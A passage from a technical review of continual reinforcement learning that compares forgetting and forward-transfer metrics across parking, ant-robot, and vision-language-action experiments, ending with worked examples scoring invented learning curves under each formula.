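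PPO also lost the diagonal skills. Its backward transfer, the change in success rate from the end of a task's own block to the end of the sequence, averaged −0.904 over the first three tasks. A success rate can't fall by more than 1, so PPO must have lost at least 0.71 on each of them. Adding EWC's penalty on weight changes improved the average only to −0.764, at the best of five settings.

The networks were large enough to learn all four skills. When the team trained for 2 million steps in total, picking a scenario at random for each attempt, all three algorithms did about as well as agents trained on a single scenario. But this kind of training requires knowing the tasks in advance, so it can't be used for an unforeseen change. Drama's world model didn't prevent forgetting either. The team suggests that Drama's policy is still specific to the current task, which fits the earlier finding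 that an actor can forget what the world model retains.

### How buffer turnover changes the forgetting score

SAC's buffer holds the latest 1 million steps, so it is possible to work out how much perpendicular parking it contains at any time.

| Step | Point in training | Perpendicular steps in buffer | Share of buffer's contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | End of perpendicular block | 500,000 | 100% |
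| 1,000,000 | End of 25° block | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1,250,000 | Halfway through 50° block | 250,000 | 25% |
| 1,500,000 | End of 50° block | 0 | 0% |

SAC was in effect training on both scenarios throughout the 25° block. The old data began to leave the replay buffer at step 1 million, and the skill began to fail when about half of that data was gone.

Whether SAC appears to forget less than PPO can depend on when we measure forgetting. Suppose SAC's success rate on perpendicular parking is 0.95 at the end of both the first and second blocks, but 0.05 at the end of the sequence. Its forgetting score is 0 after the second block and 0.90 at the end. A PPO agent that drops from 0.95 to 0.05 during the second block and stays there scores 0.90 both times. The Dublin team concludes that off-policy algorithms appear more robust, but adds that replay only delayed and slowed the forgetting.

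CORA's score assigns each loss to the block in which it occurs, so it would attribute PPO's loss to 25° parking and most of SAC's to later blocks. The 50° scenario came when SAC's buffer was running out of old data, so it is not necessarily more harmful than the 25° one.

With a buffer of B steps and blocks of L steps, where B is at least L, a task's data starts to leave B − L steps after the switch and has all gone after B steps. In the parking experiment, these points come 500,000 and 1 million steps after the switch. If the blocks had lasted 1 million steps, the old data would have started to leave at once. A score taken at the end of the parking sequence also mixes three different situations. By then, the perpendicular data has been gone for 500,000 steps, the last of the 25° data has just left, and all the 50° data is still there. (None of this applies to Continual World, where the researchers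 emptied the buffer at every switch.)

Forgetting depends on what the buffer keeps as well as on its size. Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, gave several agents the same amount of memory, about 524,000 observations, and trained them on six Atari games for about 1.5 million frames each. DreamerV3, a world-model agent, kept only its latest experience, so new data replaced the contents of its buffer almost three times per game. ARROW is a version of DreamerV3 that uses half the space for recent experience and half for a random sample of everything it has seen. Median forgetting over five runs was 2.26 for DreamerV3 and 0.12 for ARROW, on a scale where 1 is an ARROW agent's gain over random play when it trains on a single game. When the games came in the reverse order, DreamerV3's forgetting was 0.89. A variant of SAC scored 0.19 in the original order, but only because it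 had barely learned the games.

Alyahya and colleagues also ran the sequence twice and measured maximum forgetting, their term for the score at the end of a game's first block minus the score just before the game returns. Each game is then measured after five blocks of training on other games, which makes the comparison between games fairer. Maximum forgetting was 1.12 for DreamerV3 and 0.08 for ARROW.

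A larger buffer can reduce forgetting but slow learning after a change. In *CRoSS* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, DQN forgot fastest with the smallest buffer, which held 5,000 entries. But *Informative Performance Measures for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also tested DQN on a simulated robot, concludes that an agent needs a small buffer to learn quickly after a change.

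### Weak evidence of positive transfer

While training on perpendicular spaces, the parking agents also became slightly better at 25° parking, which they had not yet trained on. The Dublin team reads this as positive forward transfer. For PPO, it measured zero-shot transfer as the success rate on each later task just before training on that task, minus the success rate of an untrained network. The average was 0.058, or fewer than two extra successes in 30 attempts. With EWC, the score ranged from 0.031 to 0.067 depending on the settings, and the team does not report the spread between runs. It had learning curves for agents trained on each scenario alone, but did not use them to calculate area-based forward transfer.

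The evidence of negative transfer is clearer. When the team reversed the order and began with parallel parking, the agents did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular scenarios than agents trained on those alone. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Nolle, Cusack and colleagues (2025), reports an earlier version of the experiment in which PPO learned none of the four scenarios in the reversed order. It also reports that in agents trained on one scenario, the most important weights in the first layer differed from scenario to scenario. In an agent trained on all four in the original order, they overlapped heavily and matched those for perpendicular parking. This could mean that the first skill was useful for the others, or that the agent kept reusing its first solution whether or not it suited the new task. Nolle and colleagues think the failure in the reversed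 order supports the second explanation.

The reversed order is an imperfect test, though, because the team designed the reward for perpendicular parking. The reward depends partly on the difference between the car's heading and the target heading, so a car properly parked in a parallel space but facing the other way gets a low reward. Even after 1 million steps on parallel parking alone, PPO succeeded only about 60% of the time. When the team changed the reward to accept both directions, the agent learned to stop next to the space instead of in it, and parked successfully only after further tuning. Agents that began with parallel parking were therefore trained first on a badly specified task, which may explain some of the damage.

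### A damaged ant with a speed limit

A crash counts as a failure in the parking experiment, so unsafe driving lowers the success rate, but other tasks reward unsafe behaviour. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged ant to run and changed its body every 1 million steps. Over eight blocks, the ant started intact, lost its back legs, got them back, lost its front legs, and so on. The algorithms had information about when each change happened, which a robot damaged in the field might not have.

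At each step, the ant earned a reward equal to its eastward speed in metres per second, plus 1 for staying upright, minus small penalties for strong movements and hard contacts. It also received a cost of 1 whenever it ran faster than 2.62 metres per second, a limit that was the same in every block.

Plain PPO and PPO with EWC both ignore the cost. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID are standard methods for maximising reward while keeping the average cost below a chosen level. Coursey and colleagues added two of their own. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and uses EWC to protect old skills. CF-EWC does not change the reward, but it gives less protection to weights that mattered when the ant was speeding.

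The table gives averages over five runs. Final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes of a block. Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next visit, as a share of the reward range. Coursey and colleagues do not state the unit of total cost, so the ratios between methods are more useful than the raw figures.

| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
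|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| CF-EWC | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |
| CPO | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |

CF-EWC and PPO with EWC are the best continual learners here by reward and forgetting, but they have about 35 times the total cost of Safe EWC.

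Most of the forgetting scores are close to zero, partly because most methods came near their best performance only towards the end of the sequence and so had little to lose earlier. CPO learned faster and forgot more. Some ants ran better when they returned to a body than when they had last used it, which Coursey and colleagues call forward transfer. Under the more usual definitions, this is positive backward transfer.

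### Why fast adaptation can break a safety limit

The ant's reward increases with speed and doesn't account for the speed limit. An ant that has just lost two legs moves slowly and rarely breaks the limit. As it adapts, it speeds up and eventually exceeds the limit, so the same learning that raises its reward also leads to violations.

The costs for each body fit this explanation. PPO's total cost was 14,360 with the intact ant, 7,807 without the front legs and 5,376 without the back legs. In a similar experiment with a two-legged cheetah, PPO's cost was 20,007 with the robot intact and about 900 without the front leg. The damaged robots had lower costs because they were slower, not because they were more careful. A low number of violations straight after a switch may only mean that the agent hasn't yet adapted.

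Safe EWC works because its penalty outweighs the extra reward from speeding. Ignoring the smaller penalties, an ant running at the speed limit receives a reward of about 3.6 per step. At 3 metres per second it would receive 4, but Safe EWC subtracts 5, leaving −1. The ant would have to run faster than 7.6 metres per second to gain from breaking the limit. CF-EWC makes it easier for the agent to forget unsafe behaviour, but the agent learns to speed again because its reward is unchanged.

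A safe policy can also become unsafe at the moment of the switch, because the same movements now have different effects. An ant that has learned to run just below the limit on two legs could exceed it when it gets the other two back. Methods such as PPO-Lag increase the weight on the cost only after they have observed too much of it. An abrupt switch always changes the environment faster than the agent can adapt, and according to *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations can occur for a time when this happens.

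Coursey and colleagues saw violations rise at the start of new blocks with all their methods. Their clearest example is a robot arm that must avoid tipping over a coffee mug while it closes a tap, presses a button or shuts a drawer. CPO's violations spiked when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned later, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC avoided these spikes, but it may have done so largely by doing little, as it succeeded at its tasks only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO.

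More frequent changes can make collisions more common. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DQN agents without safety constraints had a collision rate of 5.6% when conditions never changed and 18.8% when conditions had only a 70% chance of staying the same. Adding constraints that depend on the current conditions cut the latter rate to 0.2%, with a much smaller change in reward. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), constraints that don't adapt reduced violations but remained vulnerable to large changes in the environment.

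### Size of change and size of loss

In the ant experiment, the amount of forgetting didn't closely match the size of the change. Losing the front legs and losing the back legs are changes of about the same size. Yet when PPO's ant lost its front legs for the second time, its reward started about 600 points below its earlier level, and when it lost its back legs again, its reward started about 150 points above. This may be because the ant first lost its back legs in the second block, when it still ran poorly, and its front legs in the fourth, when it had more skill to lose. In the parking experiment, a small change of angle was enough to make PPO forget nearly everything.

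In the master's thesis *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared online in August 2026, Graham (2023) trained an agent to cross mazes from the western edge to the eastern edge in as few steps as possible. Graham moved the points that define a maze's layout by varying amounts to create mazes that differed slightly or substantially from the original. The agent trained for 2,500 episodes on the original maze and 2,500 on an altered one, and was then tested on the original. Graham ran 100 trials at each of three levels of complexity.

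Graham found no statistically significant effect of task difference on its own. In the two simpler sets of mazes, average forgetting was high when the new maze was almost identical to the old one, fell by about half for somewhat larger differences, and rose again for the largest. In the most complex set, average forgetting was roughly the same at all levels of difference. Graham suggests that the effect of difference depends on complexity, but forgetting varied greatly between trials, and few pairs of mazes were very similar or very different.

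The thesis is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because neither quantity was measured well. Graham's measure of difference combined the areas of the maze's regions with the positions of its junctions. The agent only counts steps, so only the connections between junctions affect it. Stretching a maze could therefore make it a different task by Graham's measure without changing anything for the agent.

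The thesis measured forgetting as the absolute difference between the number of steps the agent needed before and after the second maze, so an agent that improved counted as having forgotten. The test was also very noisy, because the agent chose its moves at random and, with the thesis's settings, only mildly favoured those with higher estimated returns. Ten steps from the goal, the best move is worth 0.39 and turning back is worth 0.31, so even an agent with perfect estimates would be only about twice as likely to take the best move as to turn back. Two tests of the same agent could therefore give very different step counts, and any difference would count as forgetting.

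The agent also stored its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each move, so its results may not carry over to neural networks. For supervised networks, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, cite several studies in which forgetting was worst when two tasks were moderately similar. In reinforcement learning, Wołczyk and colleagues did find more forgetting with larger shifts in a robot arm's observations, but that was one kind of change in one environment, where the sizes of two changes are much easier to compare than those of a new parking angle and a missing leg.

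The size of a change may be more useful for deciding what to do with old data. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that discarding outdated experience helped simulated walking robots after large, permanent changes in dynamics but hurt them when the earlier dynamics returned, as they do each time the ant regains its legs.

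## Robot foundation models and the many meanings of forward transfer

The parking agents and the damaged ants started as untrained networks. Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers usually build one by taking a model that already handles images and text and training it to imitate recorded robot movements. A VLA can attempt tasks it has never practised but often fails, so researchers continue its training with reinforcement learning on one task after another. They still report forward transfer and forgetting, but papers from 2026 use "forward transfer" for at least five different quantities.

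### LIBERO and its scores

Many of these papers take their tasks or formulas from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task has a written instruction and 50 demonstrations by people steering the arm remotely. In the Spatial suite of ten tasks, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but it has to use position to choose between two identical bowls. In the Object suite it puts a different item in a basket each time, and in the Goal suite the objects stay the same while the goal changes. The other 100 tasks mix these differences.

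Liu and colleagues trained their agents by imitation, because reinforcement learning is hard when the only reward comes at the moment of success. Their scores need nothing but success rates, though, so researchers also use them for reinforcement learning. Let c(m, k) be the success rate on task k after the block on task m. For each task k,

forward transfer = average success rate on k over 11 tests during its own block

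negative backward transfer = average of c(k, k) − c(m, k) over all later blocks m

area = average of the forward transfer and every later c(m, k)

and each score is then averaged over the tasks. Forward transfer here is what Continual World called AUC, with no baseline subtracted. LIBERO also has a score called AUC, the third one above, but it mixes learning with remembering. An agent with a forward transfer of 0.3 and later success rates of 0.6 and 0.6 gets an area of 0.5, and so does one with 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4.

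In *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025), the researchers finish each block by keeping the earliest checkpoint with the highest success rate and treating the agent as if it had stopped learning there. If three tests give success rates of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, forward transfer is the average of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, which is 0.6. This rule also inflates forgetting slightly, because the best of several noisy results is usually higher than a later test of the same agent.

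In the 2023 experiments, which used small networks, plain fine-tuning had the best forward transfer on all four sets of tasks but forgot nearly everything. On the Goal suite, its forward transfer was 0.77, its negative backward transfer 0.82 and its area 0.22. PackNet scored 0.63, 0.06 and 0.75 on the same measures. Pre-training on 90 of the tasks could make the agents worse at learning the next ten.

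### Five formulas under one name

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) keep LIBERO's definition of forward transfer in *ACCRUE*. They test the robot every 50,000 steps while it trains on a new task and average the success rates.

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, measure success before the robot trains on the task at all:

forward transfer = average of c(j − 1, j) − c(0, j) over every task j after the first

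Here c(0, j) is the success rate of the base VLA before the first task. This zero-shot score is similar to a jumpstart.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, use the end of the block instead:

forward transfer = average of c(j, j) − b(j) over every task j after the first

where b(j) is the final score of the same base model trained on task j alone. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFAR*, also use the end of the block but subtract nothing, so their forward transfer is the average of c(j, j). *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2026) uses Continual World's area-based formula, with a policy trained from scratch as the baseline. The table shows how differently a score of 0.6 reads, with every success rate on a scale from 0 to 1.

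| Definition | Meaning of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The robot succeeded in 60% of tests, on average, while it trained on the task. |
| Hu and colleagues | Earlier tasks raised success by 60 percentage points before any training on the task. |
| Zhu and colleagues | The robot finished its training 60 points above one trained on that task alone. |
| Lin and colleagues | The robot succeeded in 60% of tests when its training on the task ended. |
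| *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* | The robot closed 60% of the gap between the baseline's average success and perfect success. |

A forward transfer score of 0.6 can be a bad result under Kim and colleagues' definition. On one of their benchmarks, a robot trained on no earlier tasks scored 0.741, so 0.6 would mean that the earlier tasks had hurt performance. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, 0.6 would be impossible on their bowl tasks, because the base model already succeeded 57% of the time and had too little room to improve. Zhu and colleagues report scores from 0 to 100, so 0.6 in their paper would be close to zero.

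The definitions do not appear to be converging. *LiMoDE* (2026) calculates forward transfer from the maximum success rate, while *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning* (2026) describes the score as measuring how well the agent learns new tasks, a description that fits most of the formulas above.

### A zero point for agents that already have skills

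Definitions of forward transfer vary partly because the obvious baseline no longer works for a pre-trained model. Comparing a VLA with an untrained network, as CORA did with its agents, would attribute everything the model learned in pre-training to the first few tasks in the sequence. Hu and colleagues subtract the base model's success rate, which isolates the gain from training on the sequence.

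Training the base model on each task alone gives a more useful comparison for learning, but that baseline can be weak. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with one robot arm, plain fine-tuning had an average forward transfer of +11.6 points over four tasks, or about 46 points in total. The single-task models scored 97.5 at hanging a cup and 100 at pressing a button, so fine-tuning could gain at most 2.5 points on those two tasks. On the last task, pushing a box, both methods scored 85. At least 43 of the 46 points must therefore come from folding a towel, where the single-task model scored only 52. That model may have had an unlucky run, since the listed settings give a single random seed.

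Pre-training also creates something new to forget. The usual forgetting scores cover only the tasks in the sequence, but a VLA arrives with many other skills that it could lose along the way. Hu and colleagues therefore set aside held-out tasks, on which the robot never trains during the sequence, and test it on them at the end:

held-out success = average success rate on the held-out tasks after the last block

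Comparing this with the base model's success on the same tasks shows whether the robot has kept its general ability. It also depends less on task order than their forward-transfer score, which ranged from 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points across four training orders of the same five bowl tasks.

But the held-out tasks are very similar to the training tasks. In one training task the robot picks up the bowl next to a small dish called a ramekin, and in one held-out task it picks up the bowl on top of the ramekin. Success on such held-out tasks is weak evidence that the robot could still, for example, fold a towel. Zhu and colleagues add that developers often include standard benchmarks in a VLA's pre-training data, in which case the robot may only be recalling skills it had memorised.

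### Why the March paper speaks of natural continual learners

Hu and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion weights, on five tasks in a row from each of three LIBERO suites, with up to 10,240 attempts per task. They first gave it a few demonstrations so that it had some success from the start. It then learned only from its own attempts, with no stored data and no protection for old skills. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, and forgetting in percentage points, measured at the end of the sequence as in Continual World.

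| | Spatial | Object | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.9 | 55.6 | 83.0 |
| After fine-tuning on the tasks in turn | 81.2 | 93.2 | 89.8 |
| After training on all the tasks together | 85.8 | 95.7 | 90.5 |
| Forgetting | 0.3 | 1.0 | −2.4 |
| Forward transfer | 3.9 | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Change in held-out success | +5.6 | +5.8 | +3.3 |

Plain fine-tuning had almost no forgetting, whereas in Continual World it lost 73 points. Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly made the robot learn less. EWC's final success rate on the Spatial tasks was 66.1%, 15 points lower than plain fine-tuning's. A method with separate extra weights for each task scored exactly zero on forgetting, forward transfer and the change in held-out success, because nothing it learned on one task could affect any other. Forgetting also stayed low over 30 tasks in sequence. Hu and colleagues call VLAs natural continual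 learners because of this low forgetting.

They credit the combination of three ingredients. The first is a large pre-trained model. The second is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each matrix of pre-trained weights W₀ and learns only a small correction:

W = W₀ + B · A

where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W₀. The third is on-policy reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO that makes a robot's more successful attempts more likely. The researchers removed each ingredient in turn on the Spatial tasks.

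| | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 81.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | −53.8 |
| Small network (12 million weights) | 13.1 | 11.4 | −63.4 |
| No LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | −50.4 |

The forgetting column is misleading for the small network, which seems to have forgotten far less than the VLA that learned by imitation. The small network started with a success rate of 66.8%, and its forward transfer of −63.4 means that it had lost nearly all of that skill on later tasks before it reached them, so it had little left to forget. With a pre-trained agent, zero-shot forward transfer therefore also measures how much the agent forgets from pre-training.

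Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for each ingredient. Imitation raises the probability of the demonstrated action even if the model would never have chosen it, which can require large changes. On-policy learning only adjusts the probabilities of actions the robot already tries, so its behaviour changes gradually. A large network has more room for changes that leave old skills alone. On a 0-to-1 measure of how strongly learning a new task disturbs pre-trained knowledge, the VLA scored 0.02 and the small network 0.16. The reason LoRA helps is less obvious, because forgetting was still 0.6 with a much wider correction of 512 columns instead of 32. Hu and colleagues suggest that LoRA works mainly by stopping a few layers from changing much more than the rest.

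Their tasks were favourable, though. They chose ones that the base model was neither very bad nor nearly perfect at, so the robot was refining skills it already had. All five Spatial tasks involve putting a black bowl on a plate, so practising one is also practice for the others. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence came from narrow sets of tasks. It tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images but don't control robots, on a more varied set of reasoning problems and found that reinforcement learning still led to catastrophic forgetting.

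### Forgetting when VLAs learn by imitation

Evidence from imitation learning is consistent with the ablation. Zhu and colleagues trained a VLA called π0.5 on real robot arms, using one sequence of five single-arm tasks and another of five two-arm tasks. They gave partial credit for steps such as grasping a cup without hanging it up. Plain fine-tuning lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 81.0 points in the single-arm sequence and 68.6 in the two-arm sequence. Mixing in stored demonstrations from earlier tasks turned these losses into gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points. Forward transfer on the single-arm tasks was almost the same with the stored data (+11.4) as without it (+11.6).

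Zhu and colleagues conclude that real-world data causes more forgetting than simulation, but their figures are not far from simulated ones. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports negative backward transfer between 0.56 and 0.76 for two VLAs that learned simulated LIBERO tasks by imitation, without stored data. The VLAs resisted forgetting only when training included some old data. With about 2% of the earlier demonstrations, their negative backward transfer was 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for small networks without pre-training.

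The same paper shows that a forgetting score is a poor measure of the value of pre-training. It trained one network design, Pi0, from different starting points, with a fifth of the old demonstrations stored. Negative backward transfer averaged −0.03 with full pre-training and −0.04 from scratch, a negligible difference, but the success rates were 86% and 66% respectively. Even where skills seemed lost, a few steps of further training restored them.

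### Forgetting with a replay buffer on an assembly line

On-policy learning needs fresh attempts, which are hard to gather on a real robot, so Kim and colleagues attach a small actor and critic to a VLA and train them off-policy. The VLA proposes a short series of movements and the actor corrects them. At each task switch, they fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations from all the tasks so far, then freeze it while the actor and critic learn.

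Their method, ACCRUE, carries the actor and critic from task to task. The critic trains only on the current task, while the actor also learns to reproduce its earlier outputs on a small number of stored attempts. The table gives results, averaged over four task orders and four seeds, for FORGE, a simulated sequence of inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. Each task lasted 500,000 steps.

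| Method | Forward transfer | Negative backward transfer | Final forgetting | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA without reinforcement learning | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.687 |
| New actor and critic for each task | 0.741 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Plain fine-tuning of one actor and critic | 0.819 | 0.427 | 0.409 | 0.685 |
| The same, with replay of old attempts | 0.833 | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.626 |
| ACCRUE | 0.823 | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.917 |
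| Hu and colleagues' recipe | 0.586 | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.594 |

Plain fine-tuning learned new tasks quickly but then forgot so much that its final success was no better than without reinforcement learning. It forgot less on AutoMate, a set of more similar assembly tasks, where its negative backward transfer was only 0.178. Adding replay made forgetting on FORGE worse. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which misjudges old tasks because it has seen only a few old attempts at them. The actor then learns from those wrong estimates.

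The forward transfer reported for ACCRUE has no baseline, so its score of 0.823 is more useful when compared with the 0.741 for a new actor and critic. The gap of 0.08 is an average over three tasks, including the first, where neither method has earlier experience. If the two did equally well on that task, the gain on the later tasks is about 0.12. Resetting ACCRUE's critic at each switch lowered forward transfer only from 0.854 to 0.841 on one of the task orders. In Continual World, most of the transfer came from the critic, so the VLA's proposals may now be providing some of the transfer that a critic used to provide.

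Hu and colleagues' recipe caused very little forgetting here too, but its forward transfer was well below that of a new actor and critic, and its final success was below that of the VLA without reinforcement learning. The recipe may need many more attempts than this experiment allowed.

On real robots, Kim and colleagues measured time to threshold, which they set at 19 successes in the last 20 attempts. Carrying over the actor and critic cut the robot's practice time on later tasks by 31.0% to 68.5%, not counting the time people spent recording demonstrations. When retested on earlier tasks, the robots succeeded in at least 18 of 20 trials.

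### Losses that recover before the end

ACCRUE measures forgetting with two scores. Negative backward transfer averages the loss on a task at the end of each later block, while final forgetting uses only the loss at the end of the sequence, like Continual World's score. The table tracks two robots' success on the first of five tasks.

| | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 | After task 5 | Negative backward transfer | Final forgetting |
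|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Robot B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Robot A has zero final forgetting, but it would have served a factory that needed it to do task 1 throughout the sequence poorly. If the robot is deployed only after the whole sequence, final forgetting is the better measure, and robot B is the worse of the two.

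With three tasks, the two scores can differ only if success on the first task changes during the third block. When ACCRUE stored just ten attempts per task on FORGE, negative backward transfer was 0.107 and final forgetting was 0.192. The 0.085 difference implies that success on the first task fell by a further 34 percentage points during the third block. Neither score reflects a loss that begins and ends within a single block, whereas Poole and colleagues' Worst Transfer does.

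Papers also define negative backward transfer differently. Hu and colleagues use the name for the end-of-sequence score, so their 0.3 points should be compared with ACCRUE's final forgetting. Lin and colleagues divide each loss by the success rate the robot had before the loss. If two robots forget a task completely, one from 0.9 and one from 0.5, LIBERO's formula makes the better learner look more forgetful, while the divided score is 1 for both. However, the divided score is unstable for a task the robot barely learned and undefined for one it never learned. By this measure, plain fine-tuning by imitation lost between 84% and 99% of the robot's success on earlier LIBERO tasks.

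## One task switch scored under every definition

The experiments above differ in their tasks, agents and training lengths as well as in their scores, so it is hard to tell how much of a disagreement comes from the formula. This section therefore applies every formula to the same invented learning curves. Two agents, X and Y, have finished training on an old task and switch to a new one. Time t runs from 0 at the switch to 1 at the end of the task block, and all three learning curves show the success rate on the new task.

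| Time t | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch baseline | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent X | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Agent Y | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The curves are straight lines between these points. X starts well and improves slowly, like the grid-world agent with frozen layers that could already handle one room. Y starts with nothing and learns twice as fast as a new agent, much like the image classifier META-KFO in the DARPA programme.

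### The same curves under each formula

| Score | Baseline | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average success over the block (area) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Area-based forward transfer | 0 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Transfer ratio (0 means no transfer) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Final difference from the baseline | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Gain during the block | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Time to reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
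| Time to reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Time to reach 0.7 | 0.70 | never | 0.35 |

X has a large jumpstart, almost no area-based forward transfer and a negative final difference. Y has no jumpstart, substantial area-based transfer and a final difference of zero. Researchers have called all three scores "forward transfer", so from the same data one paper could report that X transfers well and Y not at all, while another could report the opposite.

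How X compares with a new agent on time to threshold depends on the threshold chosen. At 0.3, X has already passed the threshold when the block begins. At 0.5 it takes exactly as long as a new agent, and it never reaches 0.7. Y takes half the baseline's time to reach any level up to 0.8, so a ratio of training times, like the one Redman and colleagues use, would be 2 for any threshold in that range.

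The gain during the block is the success rate at the end minus the success rate at the start. Pan and colleagues mention it as a variant of forward transfer that some papers have borrowed from other areas of continual learning. It can be misleading because a jumpstart lowers it. X gains only 0.20, partly because it began at 0.40, while an agent with no earlier experience gains 0.80. A high value means that the agent learned a lot during the block, which it might have done without any help from the old task.

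Average success over the block, which Kim and colleagues report as forward transfer, has a similar weakness. Y scored 0.64, but a new agent would have scored 0.48, so only 0.16 came from earlier experience. *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026) also separates what an agent learns from the current task from what it gains from earlier experience, and argues that no standard score measures that gain directly. Subtracting a baseline only estimates it, because the same agent can't be tested both with and without its earlier training.

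The final difference needs less data, because it uses only the last point of each curve. Gaya, Doan and colleagues (2022) call it forward transfer in *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning*, as Zhu and colleagues later did for robot foundation models. Gaya and colleagues trained simulated robots on sequences of tasks that altered gravity, friction or the robot's body, among other things. One of their comparison methods fine-tunes a network through the sequence and saves a copy after each task. The copies can't forget, so their final score minus that of agents trained from scratch is the average final difference. The copies scored 16% above the agents trained from scratch on a half-cheetah robot, 3% below on an ant and 35% below on a humanoid, with a wide spread between runs.

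You can't tell from those figures whether the fine-tuned agents learned faster. Y's final difference is zero, for example, even though it reached its final level in half the time.

### Small changes to the formula

The DARPA programme's score compares two tests of the same agent, one before and one after the previous task block. Suppose X and Y both scored 0 on the new task before they trained on the old one. X's contrast is then

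(0.4 − 0)/(0.4 + 0) = 1

X's contrast is 1, as it would be for any gain from zero, and Y's is undefined because it is 0/0. On the programme's range of 1 to 101, without the programme's trimming of extreme values, X rises from 1 to 41, so its contrast is 40/42 = 0.95, and Y's is 0. A rise from 1 to 11, a quarter of X's gain, would give a contrast of 0.83, which is only slightly lower.

CORA divides by the agent's own best return, which gives X a score of 6.7. If X had gone on to reach a return of 0.8 instead of 0.6, its score would be 5.0.

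Y's area-based transfer and transfer ratio are close, at 0.31 and 0.33, only because the baseline's average is near one half. The denominator matters more in Yang and colleagues' version, which divides by the gap between the baseline and the highest area on any task. If the new task is the only one in the calculation, Y's score is 0.16/0.16 = 1, and X's is 0.02/0.02 = 1. Any agent that beats the baseline, even slightly, would score 1. Their formula can distinguish between agents only when other tasks provide the highest area.

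### A shorter or longer block

In the example, the researchers chose to end the block at t = 1. They could have ended it earlier, or continued it with all the curves flat after t = 1.

| Block length | Area-based transfer, X | Area-based transfer, Y | Final difference, X | Final difference, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.31 | −0.20 | 0 |
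| 2 | −0.25 | 0.22 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.59 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0 |

In the shortest block, X has more than twice Y's area-based transfer. Y overtakes X when the block is about 0.45 long, and X's score turns negative when the block is longer than 1.1. Only the block length differs between these comparisons. X's head start helps a lot when there is little time to learn, but it helps less as X spends longer stuck at 0.6. With a very long block, X's score approaches −1 and Y's approaches 0.

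The final difference also depends on block length, but in the shortest block it ranks Y first, while area-based transfer ranks X first. At length 0.5, Y's final difference is 0.30, the largest in the table, because the baseline has reached only 0.5. It falls to zero by the end of the original block. Jumpstart doesn't depend on block length, and time to threshold depends on it only if the block ends before the agent reaches the threshold.

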